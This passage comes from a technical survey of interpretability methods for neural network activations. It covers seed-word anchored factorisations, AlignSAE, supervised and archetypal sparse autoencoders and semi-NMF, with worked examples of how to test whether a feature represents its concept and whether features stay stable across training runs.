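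Tang and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions, using SAEs with 16,000 latents. They scored only unanchored features, and counted one as recovered if some latent's encoder direction had a cosine above 0.95 with it. Anchoring raised recovery from 84.9% to 87.6% for an SAE that keeps the k largest latents on each input, and from 84.8% to 89.4% for a variant that selects the largest latents across a batch. Ordinary ReLU SAEs recovered no features with or without anchors. Anchoring raised their mean best cosine from 0.205 to 0.246, while random directions would score about 0.15. The choice of activation rule therefore mattered far more than the anchors. These data are also outside the range of the theorem's approximation, because about ten features are active at once and the error bound is 100C.

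The true features of real activations are unknown, so Tang and colleagues used class means in their place for CLIP embeddings of ImageNet pictures. They anchored 30 latents to the average embeddings of 30 classes and measured how well the latents matched class means. Recovery rose from 0% to 24.13% for two types of SAE and to 24.45% for a third. This is a large gain from 30 anchors in a dataset with 1,000 classes, but much of it may come from the anchors alone. The score matches each class mean with its closest latent, so a latent anchored to one breed of dog can count as recovering a similar breed. The anchors are also the only directions that the three SAEs share by design, which would explain why their results are almost the same. Scoring the 30 anchor directions without any SAE would show how much of the gain they account for.

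Class means also contain whatever all the classes share. In the example of medicine and sport, the cosine between the average activations with and without "doctor" is 0.86, although the cosine between the true features is 0.2. Difference in means removes the shared part, so it would usually be a better source of anchors.

Tying the encoder to the same direction as the decoder is also a problem because an encoder that points along medicine would detect some medicine in the sport input x₄, just as comparing x₄ with medicine alone did. The encoder has to tilt away from sport to avoid this, but the anchoring penalty opposes that tilt.

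### Latents reserved for labelled concepts

AlignSAE lets training find the directions and supervises what the latents respond to. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, reserve one latent, or slot, for each concept and leave a large bank of free latents for everything else. Their concepts are relations such as "birth city" and "employer". Training starts with 100 passes over the data for reconstruction, followed by 500 with the full loss:

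‖a − â‖² + λ₁ Σ|z_free| + λ₂ CE(softmax(z_slots), relation) + λ₃ ‖Cov(z_slots, z_free)‖² + λ₄ CE(V(z_slot), answer).

CE is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label.

- The λ₂ term, the alignment loss, treats the slots as a classifier and rewards the correct one for being the strongest.
- The λ₃ term penalises covariance between slots and free latents. This addresses the problem of the free copy, in which an unconstrained feature takes over the work of an anchored one.
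- In the λ₄ term, a small network V must predict the first token of the answer from the strength of the correct slot.

The alignment loss depends only on differences between the slots' strengths. With two slots, strengths of 5 and 3 give the same loss as 2 and 0, so a positive strength does not necessarily mean the concept is present. The classifier also assumes that every input contains exactly one of the concepts, which is true of the test questions but not of ordinary text.

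The covariance penalty has a scale loophole like the one in the prevalence constraint. Halving every free latent's strength and doubling its decoder direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter. The paper's main text defines the penalty with correlations, which would close the loophole, but the detailed definition in the appendix uses covariances.

### One-hop and two-hop questions

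Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented biographies of 1,000 people and on questions about six attributes, then froze the model and trained an SAE with six slots and 10,000 free latents. At layer 6, the correct slot was the strongest on every test question with a familiar wording and on 91.2% of questions with a new wording. At layer 0, it was the strongest on 23.8% of test questions, not far above the 16.7% expected by chance.

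They then tried to change the model's answer by steering. If the question asks when someone was born, adding the direction of the "university" slot should make the model name that person's university. At layer 6 this worked in 54% of cases at strength 1, 85% at strength 2 and 23% at strength 10. The abstract gives 94.8%, but the paper's count of 154 failures in about 1,000 swaps agrees with 85%. In three quarters of the failures at strength 2, the model still gave an answer of the right type, such as the wrong university.

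Removing parts of the loss gave these results, with each version steered at its own best strength:

| Version | Correct slot, new wordings | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 91.2% | 84.7% |
| No alignment loss | 16.7% | 5.3% |
| No covariance penalty | 68.9% | 4.6% |
| No answer loss | 17.2% | 72.0% |

The third row is some of the best published evidence that free copies matter. Without the covariance penalty, the slots still identify most relations but have almost no control over the answer, which Yang and colleagues attribute to information leaking into the free latents. The last row is puzzling because the alignment loss directly trains the slots to identify the relation, so removing the answer loss should not reduce identification to chance. The slots also seem to learn little about the answers. In one reported run, the answer loss was about 3.4, which corresponds to a typical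 probability of 3% for the correct token.

Yang and colleagues also report that AlignSAE concentrates a concept on about one latent, compared with hundreds or thousands in a standard SAE. But they define the measure over the slots alone, which excludes any information left in the free latents. With six slots, AlignSAE could not have scored above six.

The two-hop test uses questions such as "Who is the friend of the report of Avery?", where the model must first name the person who reports to Avery and then that person's friend. There are 20 relations and 60 people. The correct slot was the strongest at both steps on every question, but swapping the second relation changed the answer as intended in only 7.86% of cases. A standard SAE reached up to about 2.7%, and picking one of the 60 people at random would succeed 1.7% of the time. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model gathers information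 for its answer from many earlier tokens, so a change at one token in one layer cannot redirect the computation.

A larger test with 91 relations from FB15K, a database of facts, measured only detection. The strongest slot was the correct one for 98.7% of training questions and 75.7% of new ones. Every training question still needed a relation label, and accuracy was noticeably lower for relations with only a handful of examples.

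### Labels in place of an encoder

In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) drop the encoder and the sparsity penalty, and use labels to determine which latents may be non-zero. Each concept, such as "blond hair" or "on horseback", has a block of ten latents. The block takes the same learned values in every prompt that contains the concept and is zero in all others.

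Because of these shared values, the method is simpler than it looks. The decoder is linear, so each block always adds the same vector vₖ to the reconstruction, and

âᵢ = Σ vₖ, summed over the concepts in prompt i.

This amounts to regressing the activations on labels of 0 and 1, which is equivalent to LAD with human labels instead of CLIP scores and no sign restriction on the directions. The ten latents in each block can represent only what a single latent could. El Harzli and colleagues expect larger blocks to separate concepts more finely, but for that the latents' values would have to vary between prompts, as they do in the groups of directions that Li and colleagues fit to image embeddings.

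They trained the model on about 1,500 prompt embeddings from Stable Diffusion 3.5, which generates images from text. To change a character's hair from brown to blond, they replaced one block with the other and generated a picture from the result. They tested combinations of attributes missing from the training prompts and checked more than 50 pictures by eye. The hair colour was right every time, although other parts of the picture sometimes changed too. They acknowledge that hair colour may be an easy case, and they did not compare their method with other editing methods.

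Swapping one concept for another is also easier to justify than removing one. If every prompt names exactly one hair colour and one eye colour, adding a vector to all the hair-colour directions and subtracting it from all the eye-colour directions leaves every reconstruction unchanged. The difference between the blond-hair and brown-hair directions also stays the same, so a swap is well defined, but the result of removing "blond" depends on an arbitrary division between hair and eyes.

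### Labels, freedom and failure

The table sets these methods beside the seed-word constraints. The failures listed for the seed-word constraints come from derivation and small examples.

| Method | Supervision needed | Left to the data | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-word constraints | A short list of words | Directions within the seed-share limit, coefficients in texts with a seed word, all free features | A free feature copies the anchored one, or the coefficients follow the word list instead of the concept |
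| LAD (Akash and colleagues) | Class labels, proposed phrases and a CLIP score for every region | All directions | A direction captures something that merely occurs alongside the named concept |
| SpLiCE | A vocabulary with a known direction for every word | Coefficients only | Whatever the vocabulary cannot express remains as error |
| Feature anchoring (Tang and colleagues) | Known directions, or class labels to compute them | All other latents, and small movements of the anchored ones | The anchor includes content that all classes share |
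| AlignSAE (Yang and colleagues) | A concept label and an answer for every training input | Slot directions and a large bank of free latents | A slot detects its concept but does not control the output |
| Decoder-only supervised SAE (El Harzli and colleagues) | A full list of the concepts in every prompt | One vector per concept | Unlisted content ends up in the vectors of listed concepts |

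## Testing whether an anchored feature represents its concept

The procedure returns an anchored feature for any seed list, even a list of unrelated words, so deciding whether to accept the feature requires evidence from outside the fit. The main risk is that the feature detects the seed words rather than the concept. For example, most texts that mention a doctor are about medicine, so a feature that detects only the word "doctor" would usually look like a feature for medicine, even though a word search would find the same texts.

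### Low error and satisfied limits

Reconstruction error measures all features together, so free features can compensate for a wrong anchored one, as they did in the example with medicine and sport. The algorithm enforces the two limits, so they would hold just as well for a meaningless list.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE can have low reconstruction error without recovering the directions that make up the activations. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, all equally frequent. One common type of SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any of its latents.

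Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B while keeping every decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This is equivalent to a seed-share limit of 0.64 with a random seed direction, which is stricter than the 0.4 used in the examples above. The share of variance explained fell by only about 6%. Across their random baselines, they report scores of 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. A feature can therefore satisfy its limit, help with reconstruction and receive a plausible label even if its anchor means nothing. However, these SAEs had 73,728 latents. A factorisation with a few hundred features has less room to compensate for bad directions, so its error might rise more.

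### The seed-word shortcut

Text classifiers have the same problem. Dong, Wang and Shang (2023), in *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art*, trained classifiers on labels from word matching, such as "positive" for any review that contains the seed word "happy". The classifiers became confident about any text with a seed word, even when its label was wrong. When Dong and colleagues spread the same number of wrong labels at random, confidence was a good guide to which labels were right. The harm came from the link between the errors and the seed words, and deleting those words from the training texts reduced the harm.

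In an anchored factorisation, the seed direction u can create the same link. Suppose the network represents the word "doctor" at strength 5 on that token alone, and medicine at strength 1, in a perpendicular direction, on every token of a medical passage. If the cap exempts only seed tokens, u is five parts word and one part medicine. The true medicine direction then has a seed share of 1/26, or about 0.04, and a limit of 0.4 would exclude it. If the cap exempts all tokens in a 200-token passage, the word's part of u shrinks to 5/200 = 0.025, and u is almost exactly medicine. This is another reason to exempt whole passages, but it isn't a complete safeguard, because attention can give later tokens the information that "doctor" has occurred. One can also delete the seed words, rerun the model on the passages and compute u from the new activations.

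In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) found this kind of shortcut in SAE latents. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they chose the 100 latents whose activation differed most between step-by-step reasoning and ordinary text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that activated each latent most into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became more active, counting small effects and taking the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% of latents showed a large effect.

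Ma and colleagues tested 248 of the remaining latents with counterexamples written by another language model. These were texts that contained no reasoning but activated a latent to at least half its maximum, and paraphrases of reasoning that kept it below 5% of the maximum. None of the 248 latents passed. But the language model had up to ten rounds for each latent, and a search that long might also find counterexamples to features that do represent their concept. Running the same test on a feature whose meaning is not in doubt would help check for this.

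### Concepts without seed words, and seed words without the concept

The checks below use passages that were held out of the fit, scored as in the last step of the procedure. The feature counts as active when its score exceeds a threshold chosen on other labelled passages.

The most important check uses passages that express the concept without any seed word, such as an account of surgery that never mentions a doctor. Searching for seed words won't find these passages, so someone has to label them by hand or write them, for example by paraphrasing passages that contain a seed word. A good feature is active in these passages nearly as often as in passages with a seed word. If a feature is active in them hardly more often than in unrelated text, the analyst should reject it as a feature for the concept, even if it does well on other tests.

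The next test uses passages where a seed word has another sense, such as "they tried to doctor the accounts". A feature that represents the concept stays inactive on these passages, while a word detector activates. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that activation-based detectors of malicious prompts, which were over 98% accurate on familiar data, flagged 40–80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process". The words that show which sense is meant should come before the point of measurement, since most language models can't use later text.

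Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) provide 1,112 sentence pairs for a similar test in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*. In half of the pairs, a word changes meaning between the two sentences, such as outer "space" and the "space" between someone's teeth. In the other half, its meaning stays the same. They check whether the most active latent changes with the meaning. An SAE that activates at random does as well as possible on the pairs with different meanings, because its most active latent nearly always changes. An anchored feature that is never active would likewise pass the check on other senses, so passing is evidence only if the feature also passes the check on passages without seed words. Minegishi and colleagues also found that latents in GPT-2 separate meanings better from about the sixth of its 12 layers onwards, so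 a failure in an early layer may reflect the layer more than the seed list.

In an invented test with 1,000 passages, 200 of which are about medicine, two features give these results:

| Passages | Number | Feature A active | Feature B active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, with a seed word | 160 | 156 | 136 |
| Medicine, without a seed word | 40 | 4 | 34 |
| Other subjects, seed word in another sense | 20 | 16 | 2 |
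| Other subjects, without a seed word | 780 | 4 | 39 |

Feature A detects 160 of the 200 medical passages and raises 20 false alarms, so it classifies 94% of all passages correctly. The F1 score is twice the number of correct detections, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the misses. For A, this is 320/380, or 0.84. Feature B classifies 92.9% of passages correctly and has an F1 of 0.83, so an analyst going by overall scores would choose A.

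But A finds only 10% of the medical passages without a seed word, while B finds 85%. A plain search for the seed words would match A's totals, with 160 medical passages found and 20 false alarms. Accuracy would hide the problem even if measured only on passages without seed words, because few of them are about medicine and A is right on 95% of them. F1 on those passages shows the difference, at 0.17 for A and 0.60 for B. The detection score of Shafran and colleagues would also miss it unless some of the medical sentences used for scoring contained no seed words. Only 40 medical passages lack a seed word, so B's 85% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and comparing features with closer scores would require more of these passages.

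### Refitting with other seeds and other starts

A feature should not depend on a few particular words. *Badder Seeds*, a study of how researchers measure bias in text, claimed that directions computed from seed words are unstable. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), an attempt to reproduce that study, reports that the original attributed the instability to the choice of seeds, how they are paired and how similar they are to one another.

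To check for this, the analyst splits the seed list into two random halves and fits the model once with each. If the two resulting features represent the concept, each should also be active on passages that contain only words from the other half, and their directions should have a high cosine similarity. If each feature responds only to words from its own half, the features have learned the words instead. A low cosine alone is less conclusive, because one half might happen to contain words for drugs and the other words for hospitals, and the features may then represent two real parts of medicine. Repeating the test with several random splits would show whether the difference persists.

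Random seed lists show how much the procedure achieves without a concept. The analyst replaces the seeds with unrelated words of similar frequency and repeats the whole fit. The new list should also occur in about as many passages as the real one, since this determines how many rows the cap affects. Words about one subject tend to appear together, so unrelated words of the same frequency usually cover more passages, and the list may need adjusting. The real feature passes if it detects the concept clearly better than the features from random lists, especially in passages without seed words. With 19 random lists, a real list that was no better than the others would still come first one time in 20. The analyst can also measure how well each random-list feature detects its own words. If it does so as well as the real feature detects "doctor", then the real feature's success on passages with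 seed words is not evidence that it represents medicine.

Repeating the fit from different starting points tests whether its result is stable. The procedure starts every anchored feature near u, so agreement between runs may only reflect their common starting point. A better test starts from widely separated directions that all satisfy the seed share. The feature passes if these runs reach nearly the same direction and similar coefficients, and it fails if its meaning changes between runs. Similar directions with different coefficients suggest that a free copy accounts for part of the concept's contribution to the activations. Passing this test doesn't make up for failing on passages without seed words, because a feature that only detects those words may also be perfectly reproducible.

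### Steering

To claim that the network uses the feature, the analyst also has to show that the feature affects the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that the latents that detect something in the input are often not the ones that change the output. For each latent, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction would promote most if it fed straight into the model's output layer. Their input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that appear on this list. Their output score measures how much more likely the listed tokens become when the latent is amplified.

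One latent responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. At high strength it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing after "primary". Another latent had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and at a suitable strength it led the model to write a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. Latents rarely scored high on both. Those in early layers tended to detect patterns in the input, while those in late layers tended to affect the output. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that selecting latents for steering only by how well their activations correlate with a behaviour is not the best method.

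An anchored feature for medicine passes if adding its direction makes the model write about medicine while the text stays fluent. The output should include words that are not on the seed list, such as "ward" or "prescription", and the effect should be stronger than that of random-list directions of the same length. If the model only repeats "doctor", the feature probably represents the word rather than the concept. Ma and colleagues similarly warn that a feature for "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often without changing its reasoning. If adding the direction has no effect, the feature may still be a good detector, so the analyst should reject it for steering but not necessarily for detection.

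### A benchmark with human labels

Most of these checks need inputs that people have labelled for the concept. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used two image collections that already have such labels. CUB contains photographs of birds labelled for 312 attributes, such as a striped breast or a cone-shaped bill, and COCO contains everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object. They trained four types of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 latents, on image embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2.

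To compare latents with labels, they count a latent as active if its value is above zero. In one-to-one matching, each attribute gets the latent with the highest F1 score, and the same latent may serve several attributes. This works badly if an attribute is split across latents, so Klotz and colleagues also match each attribute to a group:

1. Choose the latent that best matches the images with the attribute.
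2. Cross off the images in which this latent is active.
3. Choose the latent that best matches the images that are left, and add it to the group. The group counts as active when any of its latents is.
4. Repeat until the group has three latents or another latent would no longer raise its F1.

In their preferred version, steps 1 and 3 use the latents with the highest F0.5, a variant of F1 that penalises false alarms more than misses. For example, suppose images 1 to 4 of six show a striped breast. Latent P is active in images 1 and 2, Q in 3 and 4, and R in 1, 2, 3 and 5. One-to-one matching chooses R because its F1 is 0.75, while P and Q each have an F1 of 0.67. By F0.5, P and Q each score 0.83 and R scores 0.75, so group matching starts with P, then adds Q, which raises the group's F1 to 1.

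The matching score is the average F1 over all attributes. It can be high by chance, because it uses the best of many latents for each attribute. If an attribute is present in ten of 100 images and each latent is active in ten random images, the best of 128 latents will typically have an F1 of about 0.4, and the best of 4,096 about 0.5. Chance matters less with thousands of images, but Klotz and colleagues found that the scores of untrained SAEs still rose steadily with size. To measure what training adds, they therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, matched the same way. The untrained SAE has random weights but receives real embeddings, so some of its latents reflect real differences between images.

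Group matching scored higher than one-to-one matching for all four types of SAE. The gain depends on which latents are grouped, not only on how many. For one SAE with 2,048 latents, groups of up to ten built step by step had an adjusted score of 0.40, compared with 0.16 for the ten individually best latents. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 latents per group, half of the bird attributes needed no more than five. Classifiers trained directly on the embeddings of the bird photographs still did much better than any SAE, so the embeddings contain information about the attributes that the latents don't isolate.

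A latent may also match a concept well because it responds to something that often occurs with that concept. The four images that most activated the latent matched to "sports ball" were all related to tennis, but one showed no ball. (For purple underparts, which few of the birds have, none of the top four images showed the attribute.) Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute or object, and kept 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes. The score for birds adds the net share of pairs in which the added attribute's group switches on to the net share in which the removed attribute's group switches off. For example, if spots replace a plain breast, and the group for spots switches on in 60% of pairs while the group for plain switches off in 40%, the score is 1.0 out of a possible 2. The scene pairs only remove objects,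 so their maximum score is 1.

This score fell to nearly zero for untrained SAEs, so it depends on what the SAE learned in training. It did not always agree with the matching score. For one type of SAE on the bird photographs, the matching score improved up to 2,048 latents, while the score on edited pairs peaked early and then fell sharply. Groups for attributes that the edit should not have changed also switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but 21% is high for a change to one part of a bird. Faulty image pairs may be part of the cause, since annotators in a blind recheck rejected 10.7% of a sample of bird pairs that the automatic filter had not flagged.

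### Scoring anchored features on the benchmark

An anchored feature is matched to a concept before testing, so its score should come from that feature alone. If several features are anchored to the same concept, they can instead be scored as a group that counts as active when any of them is. Either way, the score doesn't benefit from picking the best of thousands of features. Because the coefficients may include tiny positive values, a feature should count as active only above a threshold chosen on separate images, not whenever its coefficient is above zero. The baseline should be the average score of features anchored with random seed lists rather than the score of an untrained SAE, since the random lists go through the same fit with the same number of anchored features.

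With captioned photographs, the captions could supply the seed words, and the object labels could serve as ground truth. For the concept "dog", the decisive images would be those labeled "dog" whose captions don't mention a dog. Running the group matching over all features, both anchored and free, would reveal any copies of the anchored feature. If a free feature matches the "dog" label better than the anchored one does, or if the best-matching group includes both, the anchored feature captures only part of the concept.

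For language models, pairs of edited texts can replace edited pictures. One set of pairs changes the concept but keeps the seed word, as in "the doctor examined the patient" and "the doctor of philosophy examined the manuscript". The feature should switch off in the second sentence. Another set keeps the concept but changes the word, for example from "doctor" to "physician", and the feature should stay on. A feature that only detects the seed word would fail on both sets.

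## Comparison with unsupervised sparse autoencoders

An anchored feature could pass all of these tests and still be no better than a latent from an ordinary SAE, which needs no seed list during training. No published experiment appears to compare the two directly. The closest one compares SAEs with unanchored semi-NMF. Other studies measure how stable each method is and how well SAEs handle concepts named in advance.

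### Equal terms

A fair comparison fits both methods to activations from the same model, layer and site, using the same text and the same number of features. This is difficult because SAEs usually have thousands of latents and train on millions of tokens, while semi-NMF has mostly been run on a few thousand tokens. If a factorisation with 300 features is compared with an SAE that has 16,384 latents, any difference may come from size alone, but an SAE with only 300 latents is far outside its normal range. Reporting both comparisons therefore helps.

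Both methods should also have access to the same labels. Training an SAE requires none, but finding its latent for medicine usually means checking which latent best separates labelled medical passages from others. Choosing the best of many latents again inflates its measured accuracy by chance. With m latents and n labelled passages, the best latent's accuracy on those passages exceeds its true accuracy by at most √(ln m / 2n) on average. For 16,384 latents and 200 passages this bound is 16 percentage points, and for 2,000 passages it is 5. Testing the chosen latent on new passages removes this inflation.

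One way to equalise the labels is to give every method the same seed list. The anchored factorisation uses the list in its constraints. For the SAE, the analyst picks the latent whose activation differs most between passages with and without a seed word. The seed direction u, which is the difference in means between the same two groups, is a third method to compare and takes very little compute. Human labels are then used only for testing. If the anchored feature doesn't outperform u, the factorisation has not improved detection or steering for that concept, even if it outperforms the SAE.

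### Semi-NMF and SAEs on language models

Shafran and colleagues published their comparison of semi-NMF and SAEs at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. They tested detection on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small, and steering on the first two.

For detection, the language model GPT-4o-mini reads the tokens on which a feature is strongest and describes what they have in common. It then writes five sentences that express the description and five neutral ones about something else. In each sentence, Shafran and colleagues take the highest cosine similarity between the feature and any token's activations. They average these values over each group of sentences and compute

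S = log(ā_activating / ā_neutral).

The score measures the contrast between the two groups rather than how strongly the concept is present. Averages of 0.3 and 0.1 give a score of log 3, or about 1.1, while averages of 0.02 and 0.001 give about 3.0, even though the feature is hardly similar to either group.

They compared semi-NMF with two kinds of SAE. The first kind was large public SAEs: Llama Scope, Gemma Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 Small. From these they drew 100 latents per layer at random, with descriptions from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of latents. The second kind was SAEs of matched size, which they trained themselves with 100 latents on the same sentences and MLP activations as semi-NMF. They trained 252 of these and evaluated 2,520 checkpoints, selecting for sparsity and for how little the reconstruction disturbed the model's output. (For Gemma they used only the second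 criterion, because selecting for sparsity left many latents permanently inactive.)

With 100 features, more than three quarters of the semi-NMF features scored above zero. They generally scored as well as or better than the public SAEs, and better than the matched SAEs. Shafran and colleagues plot these comparisons but give exact averages only for semi-NMF.

The public SAEs had some disadvantages in this test. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the test sentences and the 200 sentences used to fit semi-NMF, so semi-NMF had already seen text of the same kind. The public SAEs also describe the MLP's output, which has 4,096 dimensions in Llama, whereas semi-NMF describes the MLP's 14,336 neurons. In d dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√d with any given vector, which is 0.016 in the smaller space and 0.008 in the larger. If neutral sentences produced only chance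 similarity, the same similarity to activating sentences would score 0.63 higher in the larger space. Real activations are not random, but the example shows that the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable.

The matched SAEs avoid both problems but were trained on very little data. Shafran and colleagues report that weak regularisation made the latents too dense, while strong regularisation left many of them dead. Their result may therefore show only that SAEs do badly on 200 sentences, not which method finds better features in a large collection of text.

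### Steering results

To test steering, Shafran and colleagues amplified a feature while the model continued the words "I think that". They chose steering strengths to reach seven target values of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's outputs with and without steering. Because some features suppress a concept, they also steered in the opposite direction. They generated eight completions for each of the 14 combinations of target and direction, or 112 per feature. GPT-4o-mini rated these on two scales from 0 to 2, one for how well they expressed the concept and one for fluency. The two ratings were combined using the harmonic mean, so a concept rating of 2 and a fluency rating of 0.5 give 0.8. They scored each feature by its best combination.

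Semi-NMF outperformed both kinds of SAE in every layer they tested. It also often matched or exceeded difference in means, which they computed from 72 sentences that expressed the description and 72 neutral ones. They suggest that difference in means picks up unrelated content that the positive sentences happen to share, especially in early layers, where attention has not yet mixed much context into each token. If this is right, an anchored fit might also improve on u, which is itself a difference in means.

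However, the target concepts in this test came from the features. Shafran and colleagues found a semi-NMF feature, described it, and then computed a difference-in-means direction for the description. (They also computed difference in means for concepts found by the SAEs.) In later layers, they based the description on the tokens that the feature's own direction most promotes or suppresses in the model's output, which makes it even easier for the feature to match. Someone who wants to steer towards medicine starts with the concept and has no guarantee that any feature matches it. AxBench, a benchmark on which they modelled their test, starts from a fixed list of concepts. They departed from it for a sensible reason, which is that different unsupervised methods find different features, but this choice means that semi-NMF's lead may not carry over to concepts chosen in advance.

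The scores were also low. Even the best Llama layer averaged 0.45 out of 2, which a feature with perfect fluency would reach with a concept score of only about 0.25. The same language model described the features, wrote the sentences and judged the completions, so its biases could affect several steps. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.8 with human ratings in a check on 50 examples, which suggests that the judging was reasonably reliable.

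The experiments support using semi-NMF to find a few hundred directions in MLP activations. None of the features had anchors, so the experiments provide no evidence about seed words or the prevalence constraint.

### A matched test with known objects

A test on images compares the methods on more equal terms. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) built twelve datasets of 2,000 collages, each collage showing four different objects from a fixed set, such as kinds of gem. They gave every method as many features as there were kinds of object, between 9 and 20. For each object, they chose the feature and threshold that best predicted whether it was in the picture, so all methods used the same labels.

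Across four vision models, semi-NMF correctly judged whether an object was present 83% to 84% of the time, only 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points more often than the best of the three standard types of SAE. With 20 kinds of object, always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time, so neither semi-NMF nor the standard SAEs separated the objects well. The SAE variant that Fel and colleagues propose reached about 95%.

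This variant, the archetypal SAE, groups the activations into 32,000 clusters and requires each direction to be a weighted average of the cluster centres. A relaxed version also allows a small deviation from that average. The method ties directions to the data, much as a seed-share constraint ties them to a concept, but it leaves them unnamed.

### Do the same directions come back?

A feature that appears in only one run is a poor basis for a claim about the network. To measure stability, researchers usually run a method twice with different random seeds, match each direction in one run with a partner in the other, and average the cosine similarities. They choose the matching that makes this average as high as possible. Fel and colleagues obtained the following results on DINOv2, with 2,000 features and about a tenth of them active on each image region:

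| Method | Similarity between runs | Variance explained | Highest similarity within a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67% | 0.999 |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55% | 0.999 |
| SAE with a sparsity penalty | 0.710 | 84% | 0.838 |
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 90% | 0.728 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89% | 0.973 |

Convex NMF is a version of semi-NMF in which the directions must be weighted averages of data points. A TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of its largest latents on each input. The last column gives the similarity of the two most similar directions in the same dictionary.

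Both factorisations look much more stable than the SAEs here, but their reconstruction is worse. Some of that stability may arise because the directions are crowded together, since a direction in a crowded set can have a close match in the next run even if the two respond to different things. The last column shows that at least two semi-NMF directions were almost identical, and other measures suggest that the whole set was crowded. One estimate of how many dimensions the directions effectively occupied was 5 for semi-NMF and 142 for the TopK SAE, although another put them at 186 and 372. Matching random directions drawn from the same few dimensions would show how much of the stability comes from crowding. The relaxed archetypal SAE may instead benefit from its initialisation. The published pseudocode starts each direction at a cluster centre, so runs that share the centres begin with the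 same directions.

SAEs can also be more stable than the table suggests. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) measured a similarity of 0.836 for TopK SAEs on DINOv2, compared with the 0.542 reported by Fel and colleagues. Nelson and colleagues' SAEs had 4,096 latents, with 40 active at a time. They used the same training recipe throughout because they had found that stability depends heavily on it. Semi-NMF's advantage in the table therefore depends partly on how the competing SAEs were trained. Bağcı and colleagues also class semi-NMF itself as unstable.

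### How much consistency to expect

Estimates for language models vary just as widely. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite earlier work by Paulo and Belrose in which as few as 30% of the latents in standard SAEs overlapped between runs. They argue that researchers should routinely measure consistency and can achieve high levels of it. Their TopK SAEs reached a similarity of about 0.80 on the language model Pythia-160M. This is close to a best case, because they kept the settings that gave the highest consistency for each type of SAE.

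Similarity also varied widely with how often the matched latents were active. Its mean was 0.51 for those active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for the most frequently active ones. Pairs with higher similarity tended to have closer meanings. When a language model rated how similar the descriptions of matched latents were on a scale from 1 to 10, pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3 and those below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

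Some researchers reply that a decomposition can be useful without being the only one possible. Song and colleagues accept this for exploration, but want evidence of stability before anyone bases a claim about causes or safety on a latent. Their own simulation shows that a low stability score does not necessarily mean an SAE has missed the true features. An SAE with 160 latents, trained on artificial data with 80 true features, recovered those features with a similarity of 0.95, but two such SAEs had a similarity of only 0.77 to each other. When there are spare latents, different training runs can produce different sets of good matches.

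Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, go further and propose a fixed set of underlying features. If every activation is a sparse, non-negative sum of such features, and the SAE's sparsity is set appropriately, their theorem predicts that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. To test this, they trained SAEs of different sizes on two models that turn each text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in SAEs of every larger size, up to 131,072 latents. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of the features matched. For principal component analysis, the share was mostly zero and never above 15%.

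These results are hard to explain if latents are just accidents of training. However, about 30% of the smaller SAEs' features still have no consistent match, and vectors for whole texts may behave differently from the token activations that most SAEs decompose. The theorem's guarantee also applies to common features first, so it is little help in finding rare ones.

### Stable directions, unstable coefficients

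Two runs that find the same directions may still use different ones to describe the same input. Suppose a dictionary contains h₁ = (1, 0), h₂ = (0, 1) and h₃ = (1, 1)/√2, and each input may use two of them. The vector (2, 1) is 2h₁ + h₂, but it is also h₁ + √2h₃. Both descriptions are exact, non-negative and use two directions, so reconstruction error does not favor either. Nelson and colleagues prove that dictionaries with this ambiguity exist even for large SAEs.

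They measured the problem by dividing the number of latents active in both runs by the number active in either. These are their results for Pythia-160M:

| Version | Similarity of directions | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative coefficients allowed | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Also with a penalty on ambiguous dictionaries | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Also with a multistep encoder | 0.797 | 0.375 |

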